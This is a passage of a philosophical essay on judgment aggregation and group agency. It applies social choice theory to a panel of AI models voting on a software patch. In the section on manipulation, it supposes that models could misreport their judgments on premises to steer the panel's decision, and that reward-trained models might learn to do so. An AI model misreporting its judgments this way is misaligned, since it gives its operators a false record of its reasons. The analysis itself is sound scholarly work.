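List and Pettit think a limited form of authority is more realistic. One member, or a small committee, settles the matter only when the votes conflict, and the others can appeal. Company directors have roughly this role, since shareholders can revolt against them. This version gives up systematicity too, because the result on one proposition depends on whether the votes on the others conflict with it.

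### Priority

List thinks the most promising option is to give up independence, one of the two parts of systematicity. A group can then settle some questions first and let those answers determine the rest.

The premise-based procedure does this, so the group installs the patch even though every model recommended against it. The result is guaranteed to be consistent if the premises are logically independent, meaning that any combination of answers to them is possible.

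It isn't always clear what should count as a premise. List and Pettit point out that one person may derive a conclusion from its premises, while another may be surer of the conclusion and use it to correct the premises. *Democracy and Argument*, by Bovens and Rabinowicz, uses an abstract example to show that the result can also depend on how far the group breaks the question down. In the patch case, suppose the models agree that the flaw is serious if attackers can reach it from the internet or if it exposes customer data. Model 1 accepts only the first reason, model 3 accepts only the second, and model 2 accepts neither. Two of the three models therefore rate the flaw as serious. But if the panel votes on each reason separately, it will reject both by two to one, conclude that the flaw isn't serious, and leave the patch uninstalled.

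Estimates raise the same difficulty. If the economists multiply their median estimates for productivity and employment, they get a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. If they instead take the medians for employment and GDP, GDP is 2,900 billion and they have to raise their productivity figure from 106,000 to about 112,000. Dietrich and List consider the premise-based approach plausible where some variables clearly depend on others, but they doubt that interconnected systems such as an economy or the climate always have such an order.

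A conclusion-based procedure gives priority to the conclusion. The panel votes only on installing the patch, rejects it unanimously and gives no reasons.

### Voting in sequence

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) examines groups that consider propositions one at a time. They follow the majority on each new proposition unless their earlier decisions already imply an answer, which they then accept. This keeps them consistent, but the result can depend on the order in which they consider the propositions.

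Suppose the panel begins with the conclusion and rejects installing by three votes to none. It then accepts that the flaw is serious and that the patch works, each by two votes to one. These three decisions imply that the downtime is unbearable, so the panel must answer "no" to the last premise even though two of the three models would answer "yes".

In this case the outcome depends only on which proposition comes last. Any three of the majority's four verdicts are compatible, so the panel keeps the first three and has to reverse the fourth. In six of the 24 possible orders, the conclusion comes last and the panel installs the patch. In the other 18 it doesn't install the patch, and it rejects whichever premise comes last.

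List proved that a group can't rule out such effects if it uses this procedure with universal domain, anonymity and completeness. Sometimes the order has a justification, as when a court follows precedent or a government would lose credibility by breaking a promise. But the order may also be accidental, or chosen by someone who wants a particular result. Under this rule, the political party that promised a tax cut and then more defence spending would have had to cut other spending. If it had first ruled out cuts to other spending and then promised the tax cut, it would have had to reject the increase in defence spending.

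### Supermajorities

A group that doesn't need completeness can leave some questions open and require more than a simple majority. List and Pettit report that a group voting on k propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one, will always be consistent if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. The patch case has four propositions, so more than three quarters of the models must agree, which means all three. They are unanimous only in opposing the installation, so the panel decides "do not install" and leaves all three premises open.

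To see why the threshold works, suppose a group accepted four propositions that can't all be true. Fewer than a quarter of its members reject each proposition, so those who reject any of the four make up less than the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts all four, which is impossible if every member is consistent. List notes that k only has to be the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set, so adding unrelated questions to the agenda doesn't raise the threshold.

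The group may still fail to draw conclusions from what it accepts. A panel of nine models would need seven votes to accept or reject a proposition. If each premise gets seven votes, with a different pair of models rejecting each one, the panel accepts all three premises. But only three models favour installing the patch and six oppose it, so the panel has no verdict on the conclusion. It could decide to accept whatever follows from its other judgments, but that would also give up systematicity, because the panel would install the patch with three votes in favour, while each premise needed seven.

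If a group wants its judgments to be deductively closed without giving up systematicity, it must use an oligarchy, in which the group accepts exactly what every member of some fixed subgroup accepts. This result assumes universal domain, a suitably connected agenda (the one in the patch case qualifies) and a rule that never overrules a unanimous group. Each member of the subgroup has a veto, so a single disagreement can leave a question open. List's example is the United Nations Security Council, which often has to suspend judgment for this sort of reason. A panel that can't decide whether to install a patch leaves the software exposed.

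### Compromise and revision

A distance-based rule selects the consistent set of judgments closest to the members' own sets. A common measure is the Hamming distance, the number of questions on which two sets differ. For each consistent set, the group adds up the distances to every member's set, then chooses the set with the smallest total.

In the patch case, any two models differ on two premises. Model 1's set is at distance 0 from itself and 2 from each of the others, for a total of 4, and the same is true of the sets of models 2 and 3. The premise-based result differs from each model's set on one premise and on the conclusion, so its total is 6. No other consistent set has a total below 5. Under the rule, the group therefore rejects installing the patch, but there is a three-way tie over which premise to reject.

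This result depends on counting the conclusion as a separate question. If the distance covered only the premises, the premise-based result would have a total distance of 3 and each model's own set would still have 4, so the panel would install the patch. There is no neutral way to weight the conclusion, so an engineer who chooses a distance measure has to decide how much it should count.

Pettit suggests a procedure closer to what committees do. The group takes a trial vote on each new question and checks the result against its existing judgments. If they conflict, the members are told, discuss which judgment to revise and vote again. In the patch case, they would learn that they must either install the patch or reject a premise. Another vote might not settle the matter, because each model could propose rejecting the premise it already rejects. Two panels with identical trial votes could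 therefore end up with different judgments, depending on what their members say in the discussion. Since the initial votes alone don't determine the result, the procedure as a whole is not an aggregation rule.

List and Pettit also consider groups that tolerate contradictions or don't accept what follows from their judgments, but they doubt that these groups' judgments could guide action.

### Who can manipulate the result

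Giving up independence lets members influence one judgment by misreporting another. If the panel votes only on the premises, model 1 can stop the installation by claiming that the flaw isn't serious. The panel would then reject the premise that the flaw is serious, because only model 3 would support it. Model 2 could also stop the installation by denying that the patch works, and model 3 could do so by denying that the flaw is serious. The company would get the decision that every model favours, but its record of the reasons would be false.

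List discusses an example from the political theorist Jon Elster. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly had to decide whether to have one legislative chamber or two. In simplified terms, reactionaries thought two chambers would stabilise the regime, but they didn't want stability. Radicals wanted stability but thought two chambers would undermine it. Only the moderates wanted stability and thought two chambers would provide it. The three camps were roughly equal in size, so the Assembly rejected a second chamber when it voted on the conclusion. Sincere votes on the two premises would have led to the opposite result. But the reactionaries could have prevented this by pretending to doubt that two chambers would bring stability, and the radicals by pretending not to want it.

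For yes-or-no questions, a rule is safe from this kind of manipulation if and only if it satisfies independence and monotonicity. Majority voting on every question, unanimity and dictatorship are all safe, but majority voting can produce contradictions, unanimity can leave questions undecided, and dictatorship can neglect the other members' views. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that a conclusion-based vote also gives members no reason to misreport.

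Dietrich and List extended the trade-off to questions with many possible answers. If three or more variables constrain one another, no safe rule can at once accept all consistent inputs, always give consistent results, treat members equally and be neutral between two competing sets of estimates.

The median rule is safe but can produce inconsistent estimates, as the GDP example showed. Averaging isn't safe even for a single variable. Suppose three models estimate the downtime at 2, 3 and 7 hours. The average is 4, and the third model can raise it to 6 by reporting 13 hours. The median stays at 3 hours however high the third model's estimate is.

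These theorems concern opportunities to manipulate the vote. Dietrich and List add that whether members take them depends on how much they know about the other votes and whether they care about being truthful or only about the outcome. A model that sees only one question has little information to use in manipulating the vote. The risk is probably greater if the model's training rewarded it for the panel's final decision, since it could then learn to give whatever answers lead to the rewarded decision.

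### Which procedures find the truth

A consistent group can still be wrong about everything. Studies of group accuracy usually start with Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns a single yes-or-no question. If each member has the same chance of being right, better than one half, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if each member is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time and a majority of 11 about 75 percent, compared with 60 percent if one member decides. A group of ten that required unanimity to accept a proposition would accept a true one less than 1 percent of the time, though it would also hardly ever accept a false one.

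Several connected questions are harder to get right than one. A model that is right about each of three premises 70 percent of the time will recognise that all three are true only 34 percent of the time. When all three are true and the company should install the patch, most such models would therefore advise against it, and a larger panel that voted on the conclusion would be even more likely to get it wrong. Voting on the premises instead would make the panel more accurate as it grew.

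In small groups, it is less clear which procedure is better. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare voting on the premises with voting on the conclusion in a university department that should give a candidate tenure if and only if both their teaching and their research are good enough. They assume that voters judge independently and are equally competent on both premises. If the aim is to reach the right answer for the right reasons, voting on the premises is always better, because it only requires a majority to be right about each premise, and these can be different majorities. Voting on the conclusion requires the same majority to be right about both.

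If only the answer matters, voting on the conclusion is sometimes better than voting on the premises. This happens when a small group of not very competent members decides on tenure and few candidates deserve it. The right answer is then usually "no", and a voter can reach it for the wrong reasons, for example by mistaking a candidate's poor teaching for good and wrongly faulting their research.

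The same trade-off appears in the patch case. Suppose each of the three models judges each premise correctly with 70 percent probability, and all these judgments are independent.

| | Vote on the premises | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of installing when all three premises are true | 48% | 27% |
| Chance of installing when exactly one premise is false | 13% | 6% |
| Chance of a right decision if each premise is true half the time | 87% | 88% |
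| Chance of a right decision if each premise is true 80% of the time | 68% | 60% |

Voting on the premises leads the company to install more of the patches it should, but also more that it shouldn't. Which procedure is better depends on how often the premises are true and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

These figures average over all the ways the models could vote. An engineer who has seen the votes in the patch case can estimate how likely installing is to be right. If each premise was as likely to be true as false before the vote, a two-to-one vote in its favour raises its probability to 70 percent. If the premises are independent, the probability that all three are true is then only 34 percent, so installing the patch would probably be a mistake even though each premise is probably true. If each premise instead had an 80 percent chance of being true before the vote, the probability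 that all three are true would be about 74 percent. The engineer therefore can't tell from the votes alone whether the premise-based procedure gives the right answer here.

A group can also divide the premises among specialists, much as a planner assigns parts of a task to different workers. List gives the example of 20 people who judge two premises and are each right 60 percent of the time. If all of them vote on both, the majority on each premise is right about 76 percent of the time. If they split into two groups of ten and specialising raises their individual accuracy to 70 percent, each group's majority is right about 85 percent of the time, because the gain in skill outweighs the loss of numbers. With only three models, though, each premise depends on a single judgment. In the patch case, two of the six ways to assign each model a different premise lead to installing the patch.

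Taking the median can work well for estimates. In a well-known competition that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, around 800 visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Dietrich and List show that medians converge on the true values in large groups, but only under ideal conditions, such as independent judgments.

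They also proved a more realistic version, which allows for situations that mislead everyone at once, such as when all the members rely on the same faulty evidence. The members only have to tend towards competence, meaning that situations that help them are at least as likely as situations that mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups are still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy typically levels off short of certainty, because extra members don't help when the evidence misleads them all. Models with similar training data could reach that limit quickly. If the models are known to err in one direction, another rule may do better than the median. For example, a panel that tends to underestimate downtime could use an estimate above the median.

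### Which conditions bind an engineer

List and Pettit wrote their conditions with groups of people in mind. Some reasons for these conditions concern fairness and others concern reliability. An engineer who connects several models may have only reasons of reliability for adopting them.

Anonymity requires that every member's vote count equally. Committee members can reasonably object if their votes count for less than their colleagues' votes. Models may have no such claim, so an engineer can ask whether equal votes make the system more accurate. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and two others are right 60 percent of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote is right only 79 percent of the time, so it would be better to follow the strongest model. If the two weaker models were right 80 percent of the time, the majority would be right 93 percent of the time, more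 often than the strongest model. Equal votes also make sense if the engineer doesn't know which model is best or wants to limit the damage that one faulty model can do.

Universal domain protects a person's freedom to hold any view without losing their vote. An engineer has no known duty to give models this freedom, and could train them to agree or rerun them until they do. But reliability is a stronger reason to keep the condition for software than for a committee. A committee can adjourn to work out how to handle an unexpected disagreement, while a program needs a rule for every output its models might produce, even if the rule is to ask a person. Forcing the models to agree could also hide a disagreement that would have helped the engineer notice a mistake.

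The fairness reason for systematicity concerns the members whose view on the conclusion is overruled. The workers in List and Pettit's example could fairly complain if a vote on the premises cost them a pay rise that they all wanted to keep. Three models would lose no pay, but their unanimous advice against the patch is still evidence, particularly if they have noticed a problem that none of the three premises covers. The reliability reason for independence is that it helps prevent manipulation, which matters less if the models have no stake in the result.

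Fairness to people outside the group is a separate consideration. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe Pettit's argument that a democracy should vote on premises because citizens can then challenge the reasons for a decision. This argument applies whether the members are people or models. A customer whose data leaks because a panel of models left a flaw unpatched has as much interest in the panel's reasons as a citizen has in a government's. A panel that votes only on the conclusion can't provide those reasons.

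An engineer is therefore freer than a committee to give up anonymity, but this achieves little by itself. Suppose model 1's vote has a weight of 40 percent and the other two have 30 percent each. In the patch case, every premise still gets at least 60 percent of the weighted vote, and the panel still rejects the conclusion. If the panel decides each question separately by weighted majority, it is guaranteed to be consistent for every possible set of votes only when one model has more than half the weight, which makes that model a dictator. To keep the panel consistent and decisive whatever the models' views, while giving several of them real influence, the engineer has to give up systematicity too.

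## Attitudes of a group that no member holds

A panel that votes only on the premises installs the patch even though all three of its models answer that it should not be installed. None of the models holds the judgment in favour of installing, but that judgment comes entirely from their answers and a rule for combining them. List and Pettit (2005) asked in *Group agency and supervenience* how a group's judgments can depend entirely on its members and still differ from theirs.

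Their answer relies on supervenience. A group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes if the group's attitudes cannot differ unless the members' attitudes also differ. The picture on a screen similarly supervenes on the pixels, since two screens with identical pixels show the same picture.

### The argument for dependence on whole sets

The argument has four premises:

1. A group agent must be able to act much as an individual agent does, so its judgments have to be rational. *Group Agency* spells this out as consistent and complete.
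2. The group must be rational whatever consistent and complete judgments its members happen to hold. The book calls this robust group rationality.
3. The group's judgments supervene on what its members contribute. No separate group mind adds anything.
4. If the group's judgment on each proposition depended only on the members' judgments on that proposition, the group could not be robustly rational. This premise comes from the impossibility theorems.

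The group's judgment on a proposition must therefore depend on the members' whole sets of judgments. List and Pettit call this "set-wise" as opposed to "proposition-wise" supervenience, and in their later book they call it holistic.

Two panels that vote on the premises show the difference. In the first, each model rejects a different premise. In the second, all three models reject the premise that the patch works and accept the other two.

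| | Votes for "serious flaw" | Votes for "working patch" | Votes for "bearable downtime" | Votes for "install" | Panel's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Install |
| Second panel | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Don't install |

The models' views on installing are not enough to distinguish these panels, though they are usually a good guide to what a panel decides. The panel installs in only six of the 343 combinations of answers in which no model favours installing. If exactly one model favours it, the panel installs in 36 of 147 combinations, and if two or three do, it always installs.

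The fourth premise has exceptions, including the patch case. Giving each model a veto over every yes keeps the panel consistent, even though each answer depends only on the votes on that question. Excluding this rule takes a further condition, such as that a no needs as many votes as a yes. The argument is more secure for agendas with tighter logical connections, such as rankings of three or more options.

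The third premise also needs care, because Don Ross, in his reply *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality*, doubts that set-wise supervenience is necessary. He suggests that systematic feedback between the group's rationality and some members' behavioural dispositions is probably enough to remove the mystery. Pettit's procedure of trial votes followed by discussion seems to work like this. The group's judgments then supervene on everything the members do, but not on their initial judgments alone. In a multi-model system, the members would have to include past ones, since a verdict in a shared file may come from models that stopped running days ago.

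### Four meanings of "irreducible"

Whether the argument shows that group attitudes are irreducible depends on what the word means.

Saying that a group has an attitude of its own can mean that no member shares that attitude. This can easily happen and is not very puzzling. For example, if a panel averages its models' estimates of the downtime, the result may be a figure that none of the models gave. List and Pettit's argument shows that a rational group may hold judgments that none of its members hold, but it does not show that every group agent does.

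It can also mean that one cannot infer the group's attitude from the members' attitudes on the same question. This is the meaning the argument supports, subject to the exceptions above. A member may still share the group's attitude. If one of the three models favours installing and the panel installs, that model agrees with the panel, but its vote on installing didn't determine the decision. Anyone who knows the rule and the models' answers on all three premises can easily infer what the panel will decide.

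A more ambitious claim is that the group's attitude explains its behaviour better than any account of its members could. List and Pettit think we have little chance of predicting or influencing a group agent if we consider only the individuals in it, but this doesn't follow from the theorems. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) calls the inference invalid and attributes the mistake to an ambiguity in the claim that the group's beliefs "depend on" its members' attitudes to other propositions. A belief can depend on many answers and still have a simple explanation in terms of those answers. A group-level explanation can still be useful when the details don't matter. The panel installs the patch under 64 of the 512 possible combinations of answers, and the statement that it judged all three premises to be true covers all 64. No theorem establishes how useful such statements are in a particular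 system, because that depends on the system.

Finally, "irreducible" can mean that the group is something over and above its members, with attitudes that could change while the members and their organisation stayed the same. The argument's third premise rules this out. List and Pettit do regard a group agent as an agent in addition to its members, but they describe its autonomy as epistemological rather than ontological. It concerns how we can know about and understand the group, and does not imply that the group is made of anything extra.

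### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List argues that people treat different kinds of attitudes as the same when they say that a court believes something, that teenagers like an app and that the markets expect a fall in prices.

An aggregate attitude is a summary of the members' attitudes under some rule, such as a majority or an average. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought all talk of group attitudes referred to such summaries, so that "the working class is determined to resist the law" just means most or all workers are. The members need not do anything together, or even think of themselves as a group. An aggregate attitude can also show up in behaviour, as in a betting market. If a bet pays one dollar when a candidate wins, a price of 60 cents suggests that the market gives that candidate a 60 percent chance.

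An attitude is common in a group when every member holds it, believes the others hold it, believes the others believe that the others hold it, and so on. Money keeps its value partly through beliefs of this kind. List adds that members can continue to believe the others hold an attitude when no one does. For example, everyone may cooperate with a regime that everyone privately hates, because each person thinks the rest support it.

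A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent and guides what the group does, even if most members know nothing about it. A state, for instance, can act on its intelligence services' judgment about a matter that most citizens have never considered.

| | What it depends on | Must it be consistent? | Does it require a group agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Members' attitudes to the proposition | No | No |
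| Common | Members' attitudes to the proposition and their beliefs about one another's attitudes | It will be if the members are | No |
| Corporate | Members' attitudes to many connected propositions, and their other contributions | Yes, for the most part | Yes |

All three could occur in the patch case. A dashboard showing that two of the three models consider the flaw serious is displaying an aggregate attitude. A policy of putting security first is a common attitude if every model accepts it and they all know this about one another. The panel's verdict could be a corporate attitude only if the system acts on it and keeps it consistent with its other verdicts. The same vote count could therefore be just a statistic in one system and something like a belief in another, depending on how the software uses it. Having such states does not settle whether a system is an agent.

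The distinction also limits the argument about supervenience. We don't expect the results of an opinion poll to be consistent with one another, so the theorems give no reason to think that an aggregate attitude on a question depends on anything beyond people's answers to that question.

### Does only the rule matter?

A sceptic can object that this shows only that the voting rule matters. Given the same answers from the models, the panel installs the patch if they vote on the premises but not if they vote on the conclusion, so the panel's "judgment" looks like a by-product of the engineer's choice of rule. The political scientist William Riker argued similarly that there is no will of the people apart from the voting procedure that produces it.

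List accepts Riker's point for aggregate attitudes, which exist only relative to a rule. In a group agent, however, the rule is part of how the group is organised. A person's beliefs also depend on how their brain processes what they see and hear, but we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. The engineer couldn't avoid the problem by picking a better rule either, because on a tightly connected agenda, only a dictatorship respects unanimity and settles every question consistently from the votes on that question alone.

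This reply works well against a sceptic who denies that groups have judgments at all. It is weaker against one who accepts that they have judgments but thinks that the members and the rule explain everything. An outsider could struggle to give such an explanation for a company, where much of the rule may be unwritten, but the orchestration design of a multi-model system can often be read in the code.

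In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) use evidence from a real organisation to defend explaining groups in terms of their members. As they reconstruct List and Pettit's reasoning, most groups satisfy universal domain and collective rationality, so by the 2002 theorem they must violate anonymity or systematicity. If a group is reducible only when it satisfies systematicity, irreducible groups could be very common. Alexander and Morley deny that reducibility requires systematicity. They think a decision can depend on the members' views about many other matters and still be easy to explain by looking at the members. They add that "irreducible" has traditionally meant more than "very hard to explain".

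The evidence comes from interviews with 21 people, most of whom had worked for the International Accounting Standards Board or its predecessor. The board sets accounting rules that more than a hundred countries have adopted, and it violated all four of the theorem's conditions. Two men chose its first 14 members, largely for being like-minded, so the board was unlikely to face every possible combination of views. It once withdrew a draft whose definition of a liability clashed with its own framework, but kept a very similar definition in one of its published standards. A forceful subgroup dominated the discussions, partly because many of the other members were not native English speakers.

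The violation of systematicity goes back to 1995, when the board's predecessor had three years to produce core standards if it wanted the endorsement of the international organisation of stock market regulators. For financial instruments, it copied an American standard almost word for word and approved it with little discussion of the content. Members may have had firm views on what a good standard would contain, but they cared more about the endorsement.

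This case shows that a group can violate systematicity and still be explained at the level of its members. It also illustrates the more modest claim about inference, because nobody could have predicted the approval from the members' opinions of the standard's content. Alexander and Morley also argue that a board doesn't need to handle combinations of views that its selection process would never produce. That is reasonable for accountants with similar careers, but an engineer usually knows less about what a set of models might output and has more reason to want a rule that can handle any combination.

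### From judgments to goals

Judgments represent how things are, but an agent also needs goals. The argument extends to goals if the agenda includes propositions about what is preferable or what the group ought to do, such as "it would be better to install the patch than to wait" or "the company ought to install the patch". The theorems apply to propositions on any subject, provided they have the right logical connections. If the group then acts on its judgment that it ought to do something, that judgment functions as a goal. The French Assembly of 1789 could have acquired a goal this way. If its members had voted sincerely on whether stability was desirable and whether two chambers would provide it, the results would have committed the Assembly to two chambers, which only a third of its members wanted.

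One weakness of this extension is that people often judge that they ought to do something but feel no inclination to do it. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, accordingly requires a moral agent both to make normative judgments and to be capable of acting on them. He also allows that some animals pursue goals without making normative judgments, and that even a thermostat can count as having a motivational state. A group's judgment about what it ought to do is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the group to have a goal. Something, such as a manager or a line of code, has to connect the judgment to action.

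Goals also have to fit together more closely than beliefs do. Alexander and Morley point out that desires are consistent if all of them could be satisfied together, but that this standard is too weak because pursuing one desire may still get in the way of another. Suppose a panel decides that the company ought to install every patch within a day and avoid all downtime on weekdays. The company could do both if every patch arrived on a Saturday, but in practice it would repeatedly have to sacrifice one goal for the other. A procedure that guarantees consistent judgments does not prevent this.

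Completeness, however, seems less important for goals. An agent doesn't need a goal about everything, and Alexander and Morley note that it can be wise for a group to leave a difficult question open. A group that is allowed to do this can use a supermajority rule and adopt only goals that most of its members share. Groups are therefore under less pressure to adopt goals that no member holds than to make judgments that no member holds.

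Even when the extension works, it may only produce new ways to pursue existing goals. The panel in the patch case derives its decision to install from a policy that the company wrote and every model accepts. The models disagree only about the facts. A new goal could emerge only if they also voted on values, as the Assembly did when it considered whether stability was desirable.

### Three hard cases

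A system-level goal is a goal that explains what a multi-model system does as a whole. It is irreducible when no component holds it, though it can be hard to tell whether a component does.

Suppose an engineer writes "get the patch installed tonight" into a planner's instructions, and the planner gives the other models small tasks without telling them the purpose. This resembles List's description of group agents whose members are each committed to at most some "sub-plan". Most of the models lack the goal that explains their combined behaviour. But the planner has it, so the system's goal is reducible to the planner's, and the system is close to a dictatorship.

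In another system, only the designer has the goal. An engineer who wants to spare colleagues night work has the panel install a patch only if all three models agree, without telling the models why. The system then behaves somewhat as if it cared about the staff, although none of its models do. Nothing in the system represents a quiet night as the aim. If installation became automatic and the staff could sleep through it, the panel would still require all three models to agree. The engineer's goal explains why the system has this rule, but not how it would respond to such a change. A goal set from outside can still become part of a system. A thermostat's owner chooses the temperature, but the setting is then a state of the device and controls what it does.

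The most promising candidate for an irreducible goal is a plan that each member would drop. Suppose the panel votes on the premises, decides to install the patch and records the decision in a shared file. Over the following nights, the software calls models to make backups, warn customers and run the installer. Each of the three models on the panel would cancel the plan if it could. If the software only works through a fixed list of steps, calling the plan a goal adds little to the explanation. The goal becomes a useful explanation if a step fails and the system finds another way to install the patch.

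But then some part of the system has to find that other way. If the software prompts a model to work out how to get the patch installed, that model now holds the goal and is pursuing it, although no model endorses that goal. It does so even if it would have voted against the goal, much as an official carries out a policy they opposed.

To avoid this, the system would have to divide up the replanning too. When the installer failed, the panel could vote on whether the network was at fault, whether a second server was free and whether it was safe to try again, and the software could work out the next step from the majority answers. The system would keep trying to get the patch installed, although no model was pursuing that aim or knew what its answers were for. The aim would exist only in the shared file and in the code that compared the file with the server's state. Engineers have little reason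 to build such a system deliberately, since a single model that knows the aim could usually replan more easily.

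## Groups that hold probabilities and utilities

The impossibility theorem for yes-or-no judgments does not cover groups whose members report probabilities instead. A model can assign a 90 percent probability to a flaw being serious, and a group that averages such probabilities never contradicts itself. But the dilemma returns when the group has to turn its probabilities into yes-or-no judgments, and a related problem appears when the members also have different utilities.

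### Averaging probabilities

In the patch case, suppose each model assigns a probability of 90 percent to each premise it accepts and 20 percent to the one it rejects, and treats the premises as independent. Each model's probability that all three are true is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 16 percent.

| | Serious flaw | Working patch | Bearable downtime | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 20% | 90% | 16% |
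| Model 2 | 20% | 90% | 90% | 16% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 90% | 20% | 16% |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 67% | 16% |

The bottom row was contradictory when the models voted, but with probabilities it is consistent, because three claims can each be probable even when it is improbable that all three are true.

Averages of probabilities are always coherent in this way. If two events can't both happen, each model's probability that one or the other happens is the sum of its probabilities for the two, so the same is true of the averages. Linear pooling, the general form of this method, sets the group's probability for an event A to w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A), where Pᵢ(A) is member i's probability and the weights are fixed, non-negative and add up to 1.

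Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) showed that linear pooling is the only method that meets two conditions when there are more than two possible outcomes. The group's probability for each event must depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and if all members have the same probabilities, the group must adopt them. Dietrich and List (2014) state the theorem this way in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*.

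To prove this, suppose every member considers outcome b impossible. The group must then consider b impossible too, so its probability for another outcome, a, equals its probability for "a or b", and the same formula must apply to both. Swapping a and b shows that this formula, D, also applies to b. A third outcome has to exist to take up the remaining probability. Because a and b exclude each other, D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y) for any lists x and y of the members' probabilities. Since D is also never negative, it must be a weighted sum, and unanimity makes the weights add up to 1.

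With yes-or-no judgments, only a dictatorship meets similar conditions on a tightly connected agenda. A dictatorship is a weighted average in which one member has all the weight, and it is the only weighted average that always turns zeros and ones into a zero or a one. Probabilities can also fall between zero and one, so other weighted averages are possible.

The theorem also requires each member's weight to be the same for every event. An engineer might want to rely on one model for security questions and another for downtime, but the combined probabilities can then be inconsistent. Suppose an installation can succeed, fail harmlessly or crash the server. Model 1 gives these outcomes probabilities of 50, 50 and 0 percent, and model 2 gives them 20, 20 and 60 percent. A panel that took the first figure from model 1 and the others from model 2 would have probabilities that add up to 130 percent.

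### Losing an agreed independence

Averaging can also lose a judgment that all the members share. Suppose one model gives each of two events a probability of 0.9, another gives each 0.1, and both treat the events as independent. Under the averaged probabilities, the events are no longer independent.

| | Both happen | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
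| Model 2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The group gives each event a probability of 0.5. If it treated the events as independent, it would give a probability of 0.25 to both happening, but averaging the models' probabilities gives 0.41. If the group learned that the first event had happened, it would raise its probability for the second from 0.5 to 0.82, even though both models treat the events as independent.

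This result is defensible, because a group that doesn't know which model to trust could reasonably treat the first event as evidence for the optimistic model. Dietrich and List also doubt that a group should preserve every independence its members agree on, since some are accidental. Losing an independence is more worrying when the members agree on it because they understand the causes, for instance when they know that two servers share no hardware.

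The premise-based procedure has a counterpart for probabilities. A companion article, *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List 2014), suggests pooling the probabilities of basic events first and letting these constrain the rest. In the patch case, the panel would give each premise a probability of 67 percent. If it then treated the premises as independent, its probability that all three are true would be 30 percent, almost twice the figure that every model gave.

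### From probabilities back to verdicts

Suppose the panel accepts whatever it considers more than 50 percent likely and rejects the rest. It then accepts each of the three premises, at 67 percent, but rejects their conjunction, at 16 percent, so the discursive dilemma recurs.

Raising the threshold helps only on small agendas. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 percent chance of losing. Anyone who accepts every claim that is at least 99 percent likely will accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, and will also accept that one ticket will win. This is the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961.

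Douven and Romeijn, in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, show that the two problems have the same structure, because the share of members who accept a proposition behaves like a probability. In the patch case, each of the three models rejects a different premise, so each premise gets two thirds of the votes, just as each ticket in a three-ticket lottery has a two-thirds chance of losing.

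They use the parallel to prove an impossibility theorem that doesn't need independence, so the verdict on one proposition may depend on the votes on any number of others. The theorem assumes that the rule uses only formal features, such as logical relations and shares of the vote, that the group accepts the conjunction of any propositions it accepts, and that the agenda contains every logical combination of its propositions. Under these assumptions, there are patterns of votes for which the group can't accept any proposition that lacks unanimous support without accepting a contradiction. The reason is symmetry. Any formal feature that justifies accepting that ticket 1 will lose also justifies accepting that each of the other tickets will lose. A premise-based procedure escapes the theorem because it picks out the premises by their subject matter.

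Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, reach a similar conclusion about a single person. No rule for turning degrees of belief into yes-or-no beliefs meets four plausible conditions, except in limiting cases. This follows directly from the version of Arrow's theorem for judgments.

A system can often avoid thresholds by acting on its probabilities. Suppose installing the patch is worth 10 if all three premises are true and −1 otherwise, compared with doing nothing. If the probability that all three are true is 16 percent, installing is worth about 0.8 on average, so the panel should install the patch even though it thinks at least one premise is probably false. The panel needs values as well as probabilities to reason this way.

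### Logarithmic pooling

Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. For each outcome o,

P(o) = c × P₁(o)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^wₙ

where the weights again add up to 1, and the constant c makes the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. Every member has to give every outcome some probability above zero, since a single zero would act as a veto.

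The main advantage of this method appears when new information arrives. Suppose two models have equal weight, and an installation fails because of the network, the disk or the patch. A test then rules out the patch.

| | Network | Disk | Patch | Network, after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 89% |
| Model 2 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 67% |
| Linear pool | 50% | 10% | 40% | 83% or 78% |
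| Logarithmic pool | 52% | 13% | 35% | 80% |

If the panel averages the models' probabilities and then takes the test into account, it gives the network 83 percent. If each model takes the test into account before the panel averages, the result is 78 percent. With logarithmic pooling, the order makes no difference. This property is called external Bayesianity, and it prevents anyone from influencing the group by choosing when to release evidence. Logarithmic pooling also preserves unanimity, though Dietrich and List note that it is not the only method with both properties.

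It also keeps the two events in the earlier example independent, since it gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25 percent. But it doesn't always preserve independence, and its results depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose two models both give 25 percent to each of the four combinations, and someone then splits "both happen" into two cases. Model 1 gives the two cases equal probabilities, while model 2 gives one case nine times the probability of the other. The pooled probability that both events happen falls to 23 percent, and the events are no longer independent, although neither model has changed its probabilities for the four combinations. Linear pooling would still give 25 percent.

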